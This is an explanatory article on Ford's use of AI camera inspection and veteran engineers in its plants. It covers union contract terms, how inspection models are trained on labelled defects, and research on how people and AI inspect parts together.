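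WardsAuto reports exactly 203 new inspectors. Its two articles link them to the 2026 Expedition, and the later one compares that launch with "last year's", which makes the hiring look more recent than it was. Ford's article is about the 2025 model, and Ford had shipped more than 16,000 of those vehicles by the end of that April.

These 203 inspectors joined one factory to check vehicles for one launch, so they are not the veteran engineers. Readers who saw in June 2026 that Ford had brought in hundreds of "inspectors" could easily have confused the two groups, especially because WardsAuto repeated the Kentucky figure that summer.

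The plant tests the Expedition's new split tailgate up to five times before a customer gets the vehicle. Inspectors check its sensors, its alignment and how smoothly it moves. They also check the liftgate lights and the USB sockets in the seat backs. A camera could check the tailgate's alignment but would be less useful for checking its movement, since a tailgate that sticks halfway looks normal in a photograph taken when it is closed.

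Inspectors then audit finished vehicles against a 166-point checklist, examining them both standing still and moving. Finally, one of 20 trained drivers takes each vehicle over a track of rough surfaces outside the plant and listens for squeaks and rattles. The driver notes any noise, and engineers later pull the vehicle aside to find the cause. Pickup Truck Talk confirms that every Expedition is driven on the track, but adds that not every Ford plant has one.

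These checks can't catch every fault. In June 2025, two months after Ford's announcement, the company recalled some 2025 Expeditions and Lincoln Navigators because a supplier had made their passenger airbags incorrectly. An inspector can confirm that an airbag is installed and connected but can't unfold it to see how it was made, so Ford has to prevent that sort of fault at the supplier.

The Kentucky plant got more cameras and more inspectors, which is some evidence that Ford's cameras have not replaced its inspectors. LaPlante told Popular Science that MAIVS was meant to help workers, not replace them. But a plant needs the most checking during a launch, because the parts and jobs are new. Ford has not said how many of the 203 were still inspecting Expeditions a year later.

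At one point, only one expert at Dearborn Engine, another Michigan plant, could inspect a certain four-cylinder engine without instructions. When that person was away, colleagues had to scramble to get the engines checked. The plant now has headsets that overlay instructions on the wearer's view of the engine, with lines showing where to look. Tim Mwenje, who coaches workers there, told The Bulletin that with one on, "even I could inspect it". By September 2024 the plant had trained more than 20 people with the headsets. The wearer still assesses the engine, whereas in MAIVS the software assesses the part and a person fixes it.

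Operators can raise a problem without waiting for a camera. Under the UAW contract, each American plant must have a process that lets employees report a quality concern, correct it and, when necessary, stop the operation. Managers must then deal with the concern at once, contain any bad parts and restart the work. This matters because each camera checks only the parts Ford has set it up to check. A worker who notices an unfamiliar crack can report it even if nobody has trained a model to find it.

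### One engine a day

Ford used to take an engine completely apart about once every three months, or when engineers suspected a problem. It now does so every day across its engine plants, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. WhichCar also reports the change from quarterly to daily. Ford got the idea from its engine plant in Valencia, Spain, one of its best performers, which was already doing daily teardowns. The daily teardowns at Essex are part of this change.

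Software selects an engine with an unusual pattern in the measurements the plant collects during production, even if every part is within its permitted limits. Workers test that engine, take it apart and examine each component for wear and assembly mistakes. The unusual measurements give them an idea of where to start.

Choosing the engine this way makes sense because one a day is a small sample. If a fault affected one engine in 100 and Ford picked engines at random, it would have about a one in four chance of finding the fault within 30 days. If faulty engines tend to have odd measurements, the software improves those odds. But the chosen engines are not typical, so Ford can't use them to estimate how common a fault is in the rest. A fault that leaves the measurements looking normal could also go unnoticed for a long time, unless it affects a large share of the engines.

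Ford cites one teardown as a success. It revealed an incorrectly fitted circlip, a small metal ring that helps hold a piston in place. The mistake could have led to engine failures, but workers found it quickly enough that Ford only had to worry about a few hundred vehicles. Under the old schedule, the plant might have repeated the mistake for up to three months.

It isn't clear whether the software had flagged that engine because of the circlip or the workers found it by chance. A camera might have caught this fault too, if Ford had put one at the station where workers fit the circlip, but no camera on the line can see the circlip once the engine is closed. A teardown can also reveal a problem nobody expected, and Ford can then add a camera check for it.

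### What the union has agreed and what it wants

The UAW's 2023 contract with Ford includes a letter on new technology that lists "vision systems" alongside drones and robots. Before a plant introduces a technology for the first time, or uses an existing one in a way that affects jobs very differently, Ford must notify the local union in writing. The notice must describe the equipment, its purpose, the expected installation date and any effect on union members' work. A national committee of union and company representatives must also discuss new technology every month. The previous contract only required the committee to meet "periodically".

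Ford also promised not to use new technology to move work from union members to employees outside the union. For example, if operators and inspectors have always checked a connector, Ford can't install a camera and then have salaried technicians check its alerts. Ford and the union agreed to look for training to prepare members for the changed work.

The letter also bars Ford from using computers to set production standards or to "initiate or support disciplinary action". This should matter at a MAIVS station, where the system records every flag and a manager could see that one station produces far more loose plugs than another. On a plain reading of the letter, Ford may use that record to redesign the job or retrain the worker, but not to punish anyone. Operators should then have less reason to resent the camera or work around it.

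The letter protects inspectors less from the camera itself. If a camera took over half of an inspector's checks and Ford left the job empty when the inspector retired, Ford would not have broken that promise, because no work would have gone to a non-union employee. The letter does not guarantee a minimum number of inspectors. The union could still complain to the national committee that technology was eroding its membership, or take a local dispute through the grievance procedure.

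In 2023 the union also objected that outside companies and suppliers were inspecting and repairing engine and transmission parts, and wanted its own members to do this work. Ford replied that there was "waste in the system with how we do inspections" and agreed to work with the union on problems as they came up, but did not promise to bring the inspections back.

The union's public position has since become much tougher. Its president, Shawn Fain, called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat" at the union's convention on 16 June 2026, about a week before Ford's press call. He compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, which the union blames for the loss of factory jobs. He argued that companies would use AI to make fewer people work harder, usually for less money, and that workers should get a share of any productivity gains from the technology.

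Fain was speaking about automation in general, not Ford's inspection cameras. According to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*, protection against AI will be a central issue when the union next negotiates with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2028, but Fain made no specific demands.

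## How expert judgement is used to train inspection AI

Poon told reporters on the June call that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". The remark was probably about design software, but it also applies to inspection cameras in a plant, whose AI is trained on labelled photographs. People who know how parts fail can improve those photographs and labels. Ford has said very little about whether its veterans do this.

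### What Ford has said about retraining its tools

In *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews, Poon said that Ford wanted to improve some of its automation, machine learning and AI tools, and so had to ensure "they were trained by the most experienced individuals".

The more specific accounts are journalists' paraphrases. Bloomberg wrote that the veterans had "reprogrammed" AI tools, but neither Poon nor Galhotra uses that word in the remarks it quotes. Reprogramming normally means changing code, but engineers who specialise in vehicle parts are more likely to help with training, by changing the examples a model learns from. TechSpot reports that the veterans shape how Ford collects data, interprets it and feeds it into its models, which supports this reading.

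According to Quartz, Galhotra said the specialists had overhauled the tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line. If so, the tools are not MAIVS or AiTriz, which examine parts already on the line. But Galhotra was quoted as saying that the specialists themselves look for failure points before a part reaches the plant, so Quartz may have attributed the specialists' work to the software.

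Ford's written statements don't mention the veterans training AI. In its June press release, Ford (2026) describes them reviewing designs. In the July statement, which Rosenholtz printed, Ford mentions combining AI's pattern recognition with human engineering experience but doesn't explain how. Ford has not disclosed which tools the veterans retrained, what data they used or what procedure they followed. It also hasn't published test results from before and after the retraining.

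The only training procedure Ford has described is for MAIVS. Ford collects pictures of good and bad parts, trains models on them and loads the models onto the phones, according to WardsAuto's report on Barger's conference talk. WardsAuto doesn't mention the veterans or identify who decides which parts are bad. In the press release, Ford connects its cameras with operators rather than the veterans. Bryce Currie, the chief manufacturing officer, said operators were contributing more than eight ideas per project and that Ford was supporting them with investments such as AI vision systems. Using operators' ideas makes sense because someone who fits the same plug hundreds of times a shift may know more about how it goes wrong than an engineer who reviews drawings.

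### How a team trains an inspection model

Suppose a plant wants a camera to check the rubber seal around a car door. The team first has to decide what counts as a defect. Everybody would reject a seal with a gap at the corner, but a slight wrinkle is harder to judge. It may be harmless along the bottom of the door but let in water at the top corner. An engineer who has read years of warranty claims about leaks can tell the team which wrinkles matter. Without that advice, the team may define defects by what is easy to see in a photograph.

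Next, the team collects pictures of good and bad seals. Bad seals are rare. If the station flagged one part in 375, as MAIVS does overall, it would need to check nearly 19,000 seals to collect 50 flagged ones, and some of those would be false alarms. The team can save time by fitting some seals badly on purpose. An experienced operator can help make these staged faults look like real ones. The operator may know, for example, that the rubber gets stiff on cold mornings and lifts at one particular corner. The team also needs pictures of good seals on doors of every colour, or the model may treat an unusual colour as a fault.

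People then label the pictures. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives several causes of labelling errors in factory data, including non-expert labellers, poor communication, and experts who use different terms for the same thing. If one inspector calls a fault a "twist" and another calls it a "roll", a model will treat one defect as two.

Software can speed up the work by suggesting a label for a person to confirm, but the suggestion can influence the person's choice. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared labels that people gave with and without a suggestion. Suggestions made people more likely to choose the suggested label in two collections of everyday photographs, particularly for kitchen items, but had little or no effect in a collection of street scenes. A team labelling inspection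 pictures should therefore hide the suggestion when a picture is hard to judge, since a labeller in doubt may accept a suggested "good".

To settle borderline cases, the team can keep agreed samples, such as one seal with the worst wrinkle it will accept and another with the mildest wrinkle it will reject. Two inspectors who disagree about a picture can compare it with the samples. If they still disagree, a senior colleague decides and adds the case to the set, which stays in the plant after that person retires.

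Experts can train reviewers to check other people's labels, which is cheaper than labelling every picture themselves. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) presents a collection of pictures of damaged civil structures. An outside company labelled the pictures in batches, following detailed guidelines, and reviewers trained by the experts checked 10% of each batch. If more than 10% of the labels in the sample were false or missing, the whole batch went back for correction.

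The team then divides the labelled pictures between training and testing. If it has ten photographs of one seal, it should put all ten in the same group, or the model may score well on the test by recognising a seal it saw in training. Choosing the test pictures at random may also leave out a rare defect that is expensive to repair. Someone who knows the repair history can make sure the test includes it.

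The team has to retrain the model when the part or the lighting changes, for instance when a new supplier's rubber is shinier. The team may also change which flaws it accepts. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) tested what happens when people decide to accept flaws they used to reject. An existing detector called GLASS still gave those flaws high anomaly scores, while the researchers' new method, RePaste, gave them low ones. So a team that decides to accept slight wrinkles should check that the retrained model accepts them too.

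### How a perfect score can hide missed defects

Suppose the team tests two models on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show defective seals. The labellers marked 15 of those 50 as good because they thought a wrinkle at the top corner was harmless, and they made the same mistake in the training pictures. Model A reproduces the labels exactly, including the mistakes, and Model B finds every real defect without any false alarms.

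| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled defects found | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 15 |
| Test score | 100% | 98.5% |
| Real defects found | 35 of 50 (70%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Real false alarms | 0 | 0 |

The team would choose Model A, although it misses 30% of the defects, because Model B seems to raise 15 false alarms. All 15 are real defects that were labelled incorrectly.

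The labellers got 98.5% of the pictures right, but defects are so rare that 15 mistakes are enough to hide almost a third of them. Testing on more pictures would not help if the same people labelled them. Correcting only the training labels would make the results look worse, because the retrained model would behave more like Model B and score lower. The team can see the problem only if it corrects the test labels.

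An expert who rechecked 100 of the 965 pictures marked "good", chosen at random, would have about a one in five chance of finding none of the 15 mistakes. Checking Model B's apparent false alarms would be quicker, because they include all 15. Real teams don't have a perfect model, but they can start with pictures where a model's result differs from the label. But Penquitt and colleagues found that programs for finding label errors, which had worked well on artificial errors, struggled with real ones.

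The same researchers had people relabel four widely used collections of photographs, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. Experts then checked samples for objects the labels had missed. In COCO, the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects and the new ones missed 6.1%. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the rate fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. Using the new labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same.

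That last finding is reassuring for a team that only wants to know which of two models is better. The ranking is wrong in the example because Model A has learned the labellers' mistake. But even when the ranking is right, a team with flawed test labels doesn't know how many defects its chosen model will miss.

### How much bad labels and scarce defects matter

Taken literally, Poon's remark is too strong, because a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If labellers make scattered mistakes, most wrinkled seals still have the right label, and the model can learn from those. But if labellers mark every wrinkle at the top corner as good, the model will probably learn to pass all seals wrinkled there.

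*Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) provides evidence that scattered labelling mistakes do little harm. The researchers added random errors to 5% of the labels used to train a defect detector. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed defects and false alarms, fell by only 0.006. They did not test what happens when labellers repeat the same mistake, which is more dangerous. People who don't know how a part fails are likely to do this, so the experiment may understate the value of experienced labellers.

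*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a harsher test of models that learn only from pictures of good parts. The researchers replaced 4%, 8% and then 16% of those pictures with pictures of defective parts. They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random defective part a higher anomaly score than a random good one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect model scores 100%.

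Five of the six models lost about two points with 4% of the training pictures replaced, and between three and five points with 16% replaced. The sixth model's score unexpectedly rose. The researchers took the defective pictures from the test set, so the test may have become easier for that model.

Some models had more trouble showing where a defect was. PatchCore, a widely used method that compares new parts with stored examples of good ones, dropped from 91.4% to 81.9% on a measure of how well it locates defects when only 4% of the pictures were mislabelled. Once PatchCore has stored a defect as an example of a good part, similar defects will closely match it. Another method dropped only from 92.9% to 91.5%, so choosing a suitable method can help as much as sorting the pictures carefully.

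An error rate of 16% is unlikely in a car plant. According to the same paper, human inspectors can miss up to 25% of some types of defect. But if 4% of a plant's seals were defective and inspectors missed a quarter of those, only about 1% of the seals they passed would be bad. *ISP-AD* (2025) estimated that 2–5% of the labels in one set of real factory pictures were wrong. At these rates, most of the models in the experiment would lose only a point or two.

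Labellers disagree much more when the defects are hard to recognise. Early in the project that became *Cracks in the Foundation*, several non-experts labelled the same pictures. Their agreement on which defects were present was only 25%, the score two people would get if each marked eight defects and only two matched. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a defect, not about where its edges were. The researchers concluded that a majority vote among non-experts could not replace expertise. This is the strongest evidence here for Poon's view that experienced people should train the tools, although cracks in concrete may be harder to judge than a loose plug.

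Experts may be needed less when defects are easier to define. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* describes a very large collection of industrial pictures labelled by software. Three inspection experts then relabelled 6,000 of them, covering 351 types of defect, and the researchers found that the experts' labels agreed well with the software's. A factory might therefore ask its experts to check a sample instead of labelling everything.

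A shortage of defect pictures is also less of a problem than it used to be. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared models trained with one example of a defect and with ten. The paper's new method had an AUROC of 93.8% with one example, about the same as an older method's 93.9% with ten. The older method scored 75.5% with one example, and the new one scored 98.2% with ten. However, these results are from MVTec AD, a collection of tidy, well-lit pictures that are now easy for the best methods.

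### Models that need few or no labelled defects

Some methods avoid labelling defects. An anomaly detection model learns what good parts look like and flags anything different. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) describe one that they entered in a competition this year. It uses DINOv3, a large image model already trained by other researchers, to turn each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and it stores a selection of these lists from pictures of good parts. It then looks for the closest stored match to each patch of a new picture and flags any patch without a close match as suspicious.

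The system also needs a threshold for how much a picture can differ from the good examples. Roming and colleagues hold back one in eight of the good pictures and measure how far their patches are from the stored ones. They set the threshold at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the distance that 95% of these patches fall below. When the part changes, the team can photograph some good examples and repeat the process without having to find defective ones.

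The competition used the MVTec AD 2 dataset, which shows eight kinds of object in changing light and is harder than its predecessor, MVTec AD. The score, pixel F1, combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the system marks.

| Object | F1, lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
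| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Vial | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Can | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The method improves on the best entry in last year's competition, which averaged 53.8% and 51.4%. Its performance varies widely by product, though. It is good at finding flaws in fabric but almost useless on cans, whose defects can be hard even for people to see.

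The pixel score measures how accurately a system marks the area of a defect, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that it finds 57% of the defects. If the system marks only half of a scratch, its score falls, although a factory would still catch the part. *RoBiS* (2025), last year's second-best system by average score, had pixel scores of 51.0% and 46.5% but scored about 80% for deciding whether a whole picture showed a defect. That 80% depends on the mix of pictures, because if two-thirds of them showed defects, a system that flagged every picture would get the same score.

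Older results can make these methods look better than they are. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested the method that last year's best entries were largely based on. The method's AUROC for whole pictures was 99.7% on MVTec AD, but only 62% to 66% on MVTec AD 2, even after retraining. Part of the drop may come from shrinking the pictures, which can hide tiny defects. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) put new backgrounds behind the objects in MVTec AD, which lowered the scores of popular methods by 1.7 to 16 points. This matters in a car plant, where hoses and people's arms may appear behind the part.

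Roming and colleagues found that their system often fails to detect missing things, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. That would be a serious weakness at Ford, since Barger listed missing components among the faults MAIVS catches. A model trained on labelled pictures of an empty clip can learn to detect that fault. This may be one reason Ford collects pictures of bad parts as well as good ones.

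Factories can also make artificial defects by adding scratches or stains to pictures of good parts. The software records where it adds them, so nobody has to label them. *ISP-AD* combined artificial defects with a small number of real ones, which gave the model features that the artificial ones lacked. The paper also notes that factories often know the causes of their defects in advance, so a model may not have to handle every possible fault. Experienced staff know which faults to imitate. For example, if a robot's gripper sometimes tears the door seal, the artificial tears should be where the gripper holds it.

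General vision-language models could reduce the work further. These models take pictures and text, so an engineer could show one a photograph and ask whether a plug is fully inserted, without training it for that plug. The MMAD benchmark tests such models on industrial pictures. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes its seven tasks, which range from deciding whether an object is defective to analysing the defect. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for using multiple-choice questions, which are unlike the open questions in a real inspection.

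Published comparisons also fall behind quickly. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection* appeared in February and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A month later, *M3-AD* (2026) tested small commercial models, such as GPT-5.1-Mini, because factories need fast and cheap answers. Neither comparison shows what the strongest models can do now. Even a very capable model would need to be told which wrinkles a particular plant accepts. The team could show it the agreed samples, so an expert would need to provide a few pictures instead of thousands.

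### Are the veterans training their replacements?

Rosenholtz took a gloomy view of the retraining, writing in Motor1 that Ford brought workers back "temporarily to train their own replacements". Ford told Motor1 in a statement that the specialists work alongside newer team members and that the company was "teaching the next generation", but it did not say that the specialists' jobs were permanent or that AI would never take over their reviews.

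There is no evidence that the jobs are temporary. Ford promoted some of these people from within, and companies don't usually promote engineers into jobs they plan to abolish soon. The younger engineers may well take over when the veterans retire, and teaching them now should help Ford avoid losing the veterans' knowledge again. According to The Autopian, the Automotive News feature found that most of the valuable collaboration was still between people.

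The charge is more plausible for particular tasks. Once an expert has helped a team decide which wrinkles matter, a camera can apply that decision to every door without the expert. But operators and plant inspectors are the ones who check door seals, so a better camera threatens them more than it does the veteran engineers. New vehicles also have new parts, and someone has to decide again what counts as a defect, though that may take only a few experts as methods improve.

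The veterans have more reason to worry about design software. If they teach it to find weak points in a drawing, it will learn the job they do in their weekly reviews. Farley's prediction about white-collar jobs makes that worry harder to dismiss. A first sign would be Ford letting the software approve some designs without a review, but Ford has not announced a plan to do so.

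## How people supervise an inspection camera in use

Even a well-trained inspection camera makes mistakes, so people have to supervise it. They set the alarm threshold, which determines how suspicious a part must look before the camera flags it. They also check each alarm and either correct the part or dismiss the alarm. At careful plants, people also re-examine some of the parts the camera passed and watch for a decline in accuracy as lenses get dirty, lighting changes or suppliers alter their parts.

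Ford has described only the handling of alarms in any detail.

| Task | What Ford has said | Who does it at Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The phone gives a pass or a fail | Not disclosed |
| Checking alarms | Fix the part, then close the record | Operator, then process coach |
| Re-examining passed parts | Nothing about doing this to test the cameras | Not disclosed |
| Watching for decline | Nothing | Not disclosed |

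WardsAuto doesn't mention the veteran engineers in its account of the alarms, and the "internal auditors" in Rogelberg's article audit designs, not cameras. Inspectors at Kentucky Truck Plant check finished vehicles and probably find some faults that a camera missed. Their findings can be used to measure the camera's accuracy only if somebody traces each fault to the station that missed it.

### Setting the alarm threshold

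An inspection model usually scores each picture, and the software compares the score with a cutoff to decide whether the part passes or fails. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. They used scores from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless) and treated anything below 90 as suspect. A cutoff of 95 would catch at least as many defects but would probably also flag more good parts.

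Suppose 10,000 parts pass a camera and 20 of them are defective. Three invented settings might work like this:

| Sensitivity | Defects caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 of 20 | 499 (5% of good parts) | 1 in 26 |
| Medium | 19 of 20 | 100 (1%) | 1 in 6 |
| Low | 16 of 20 | 10 (0.1%) | 3 in 5 |

At the medium setting, the camera correctly passes 99% of good parts, but five out of six alarms are false because there are 499 good parts for every defective one.

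The best sensitivity setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, note that rejecting a good product wastes it, while accepting a bad one may let the defect travel further down the line. A false alarm about a loose plug does less harm than wasting a product, because the operator only has to look at the plug. If a look takes 10 seconds and a missed plug takes three hours to repair later, moving from medium to high sensitivity adds a little over an hour of looking and saves three hours of repair. This assumes that an operator who has had 25 false alarms for every real one still checks each alarm carefully.

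### Dismissed alarms and second checks

At the medium setting, the camera catches 95% of the defects. If the operator wrongly dismisses a tenth of the true alarms, the catch rate falls to 85.5%, and the operator's mistakes let through almost twice as many defects as the camera's. An operator who can check a plug by pushing on it should rarely make this mistake, but it is easier to make with a faint crack or a slightly wrinkled seal.

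The plant could add a second inspector to check the 9,881 parts that the camera passed. If this inspector finds 80% of the defects among them, the two checks together catch 99% of all defects, not counting any wrong dismissals. At five seconds a part, the inspector would need nearly 14 hours to check these parts, which on average include one defective part.

With the wrong dismissals included, the total is only 89.5%, because the second inspector never sees the parts that the operator dismissed. Nearly two of those roughly 102 parts are defective. Rechecking them with the same 80% success rate would add 7.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points for rechecking all the passed parts. A plant with little time for second checks should recheck the dismissed parts first. Ford's process coaches may already recheck these parts when they close a record, but Ford has not said whether they examine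 the part themselves.

The 99% figure also depends on the second inspector finding defects the camera missed as reliably as any others. That is often untrue, because whatever hid a fault from the camera, such as a hose in front of a connector, may hide it from a person too. If the inspector finds only 20% of the defects the camera missed, the combined rate is 96%, and the second check adds one percentage point instead of four. An electrical test of the connector would be less likely than a second visual check to miss the same defects as the camera.

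Two people checking the same thing aren't fully independent either, because each usually knows about the other, and this can change how hard they look. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that two inspectors who each find 70% of defects would together find 91% if they were independent.

### How well people inspect by eye

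The 80% in the example is close to the usual figure for human inspectors. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test of 82 working inspectors from the American nuclear weapons programme on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors on the invented line would throw out almost 3,500 good parts to catch 17 bad ones. The paper describes such a high scrap rate as unusual, and inspectors of weapon parts have good reason to be cautious.

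Those inspectors also rated their confidence in each decision, so that a colleague could recheck the parts they were unsure about. In slides from halfway through the project, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), See thought this might improve accuracy, but the finished study found it neither effective nor efficient. The slides also summarise inspection research since the 1950s, in which error rates of 20% to 30% were common and people missed defects more often than they raised false alarms. In See's early results, accuracy varied from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect, so an inspector with a good average may still almost always miss one type.

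*Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (2021) gives a range of 50% to 80% for machined parts. Getting near 80% takes considerable training, which many manufacturers don't provide.

People miss more defects when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people could tell targets from other things about equally well in both conditions, but needed more evidence before reporting a rare one. Professionals such as radiologists were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger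 effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

A camera changes how often the people who work with it encounter defects. On the invented line, an inspector without a camera would get one defective part in 500. An operator who checks only the alarms gets one in six, so rarity should be much less of a problem. But the inspector who rechecks the passed parts gets only one in nearly 10,000, which makes the assumed 80% optimistic.

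*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Airports try to counter it by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A factory could similarly add known bad parts to a batch that an inspector is rechecking, which would also show how many the inspector misses.

The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. Quality Magazine has an anecdote about a submarine repair job with 12-hour shifts, where about half of the X-ray readings made between midnight and 5 a.m. were wrong. The managers then had a fresh crew make the final decisions. In the laboratory study *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students searched pictures of circuit boards for about 90 minutes. Their time per picture fell from roughly 19 seconds to 11, but this may have been due to practice rather than tiredness.

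Experience doesn't always help people find defects. In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection* (2022), experts found more defects than novices in a two-minute simulated inspection, but still only 19% to 41% of them. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (2021) tested 50 people on aircraft engine blades and found no significant effect of expertise or years of work, though dirt on the blades and the type of defect did matter. So Ford wouldn't necessarily catch more loose plugs by having veteran engineers look for them, and better lighting might help more.

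### Do people and AI inspect better together?

The Siemens experiment is one of the few to test this with factory workers. Senoner and colleagues had 48 of them judge 200 pictures of circuit boards each. Every worker saw the AI's quality score. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI had found something unusual.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
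|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good parts wrongly rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The second row follows from the study's averages. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone on both measures. Workers who also saw the heatmap found as many defects as the AI and rejected fewer good parts. Both groups took about five seconds a picture. The study had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much the AI improved on unaided inspection.

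Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. But the AI's error rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 pictures, so the result could differ with another set of boards.

The workers knew the products and had a realistic time limit, but they judged still pictures on a screen, and 14% of the boards were defective. At a MAIVS station, the operator has the real part within reach. A heatmap would also add less there if the photograph shows a single plug, because the operator already knows from a "fail" where to look. It would be more useful in Hangzhou, where one station photographs hundreds of parts.

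The same researchers repeated the test with 113 American radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. The heatmap improved overall accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with and without it found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. Those with the heatmap overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, 50.8% against 57.7%. Showing people the reason for an alarm therefore doesn't reliably help them recognise a wrong one.

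A heatmap can also highlight the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated this with pictures of chocolate moulds. In their second experiment, 30 people had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 bars in a mould was cracked. They first read whether a simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box marked the supposed fault.

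Errors fell from 32.7% to 1.9% when the box was in the right place, but rose from 29.3% to 54.1% when it was on an undamaged bar and the crack was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that errors rose because people with a misplaced box spent less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box) and were less likely to look at the crack.

The boxes still cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were correct. At these rates, boxes on faulty moulds would do more harm than good only if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. The five-second limit resembles work on a production line, but the participants came from a university's volunteer pool and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty.

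Displaying an AI's confidence may help inspectors more than highlighting the part of the image it used. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, visual explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, while displaying the AI's confidence helped more. A plant could do this cheaply if its model already calculates a confidence score.

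The test most like a working production line took place at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen appliances. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that moves a camera over each cooker hood while an operator checks whatever the AI flags. The AI was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the illuminated button icons looked like defects.

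The quality check took 61 seconds instead of 82, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators looked at the hood 82% less often and found the work less mentally demanding. But Ünal and colleagues don't report whether more or fewer defective hoods left the station. The operator can correct a false alarm, but one person who looks less often is less likely to notice a defect that the camera missed. The test also differs from Ford's moving line, because a hood has to stand still for three seconds before the inspection begins.

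### When people accept wrong advice

An AI that is usually right can make people less attentive. In Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment, 42 students worked either alone or after a robot that marked defects for them. The robot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

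Both groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about as much of it, so a supervisor timing their work would have seen nothing wrong. The students with the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the students had no experience of factory inspection. An operator who has seen a camera judge thousands of plugs correctly might trust it more than the students trusted the robot.

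Hiding the first result may keep the second inspector alert. In her 2024 experiments with pairs of people, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort when the second person couldn't see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, the second person spent less time searching but still found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both versions, pairs found more targets than people working alone. To recheck parts that a camera passed, a plant could mix them with flagged parts without telling the inspector which are which.

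Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Wrong AI advice did less harm in a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025). It lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or by 9.6 among students, while correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found that background knowledge also helped people looking for visual defects in video games. These tasks differ greatly from assembly-line inspection, but the findings suggest that an operator who knows a part well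 is more likely to question a wrong result.

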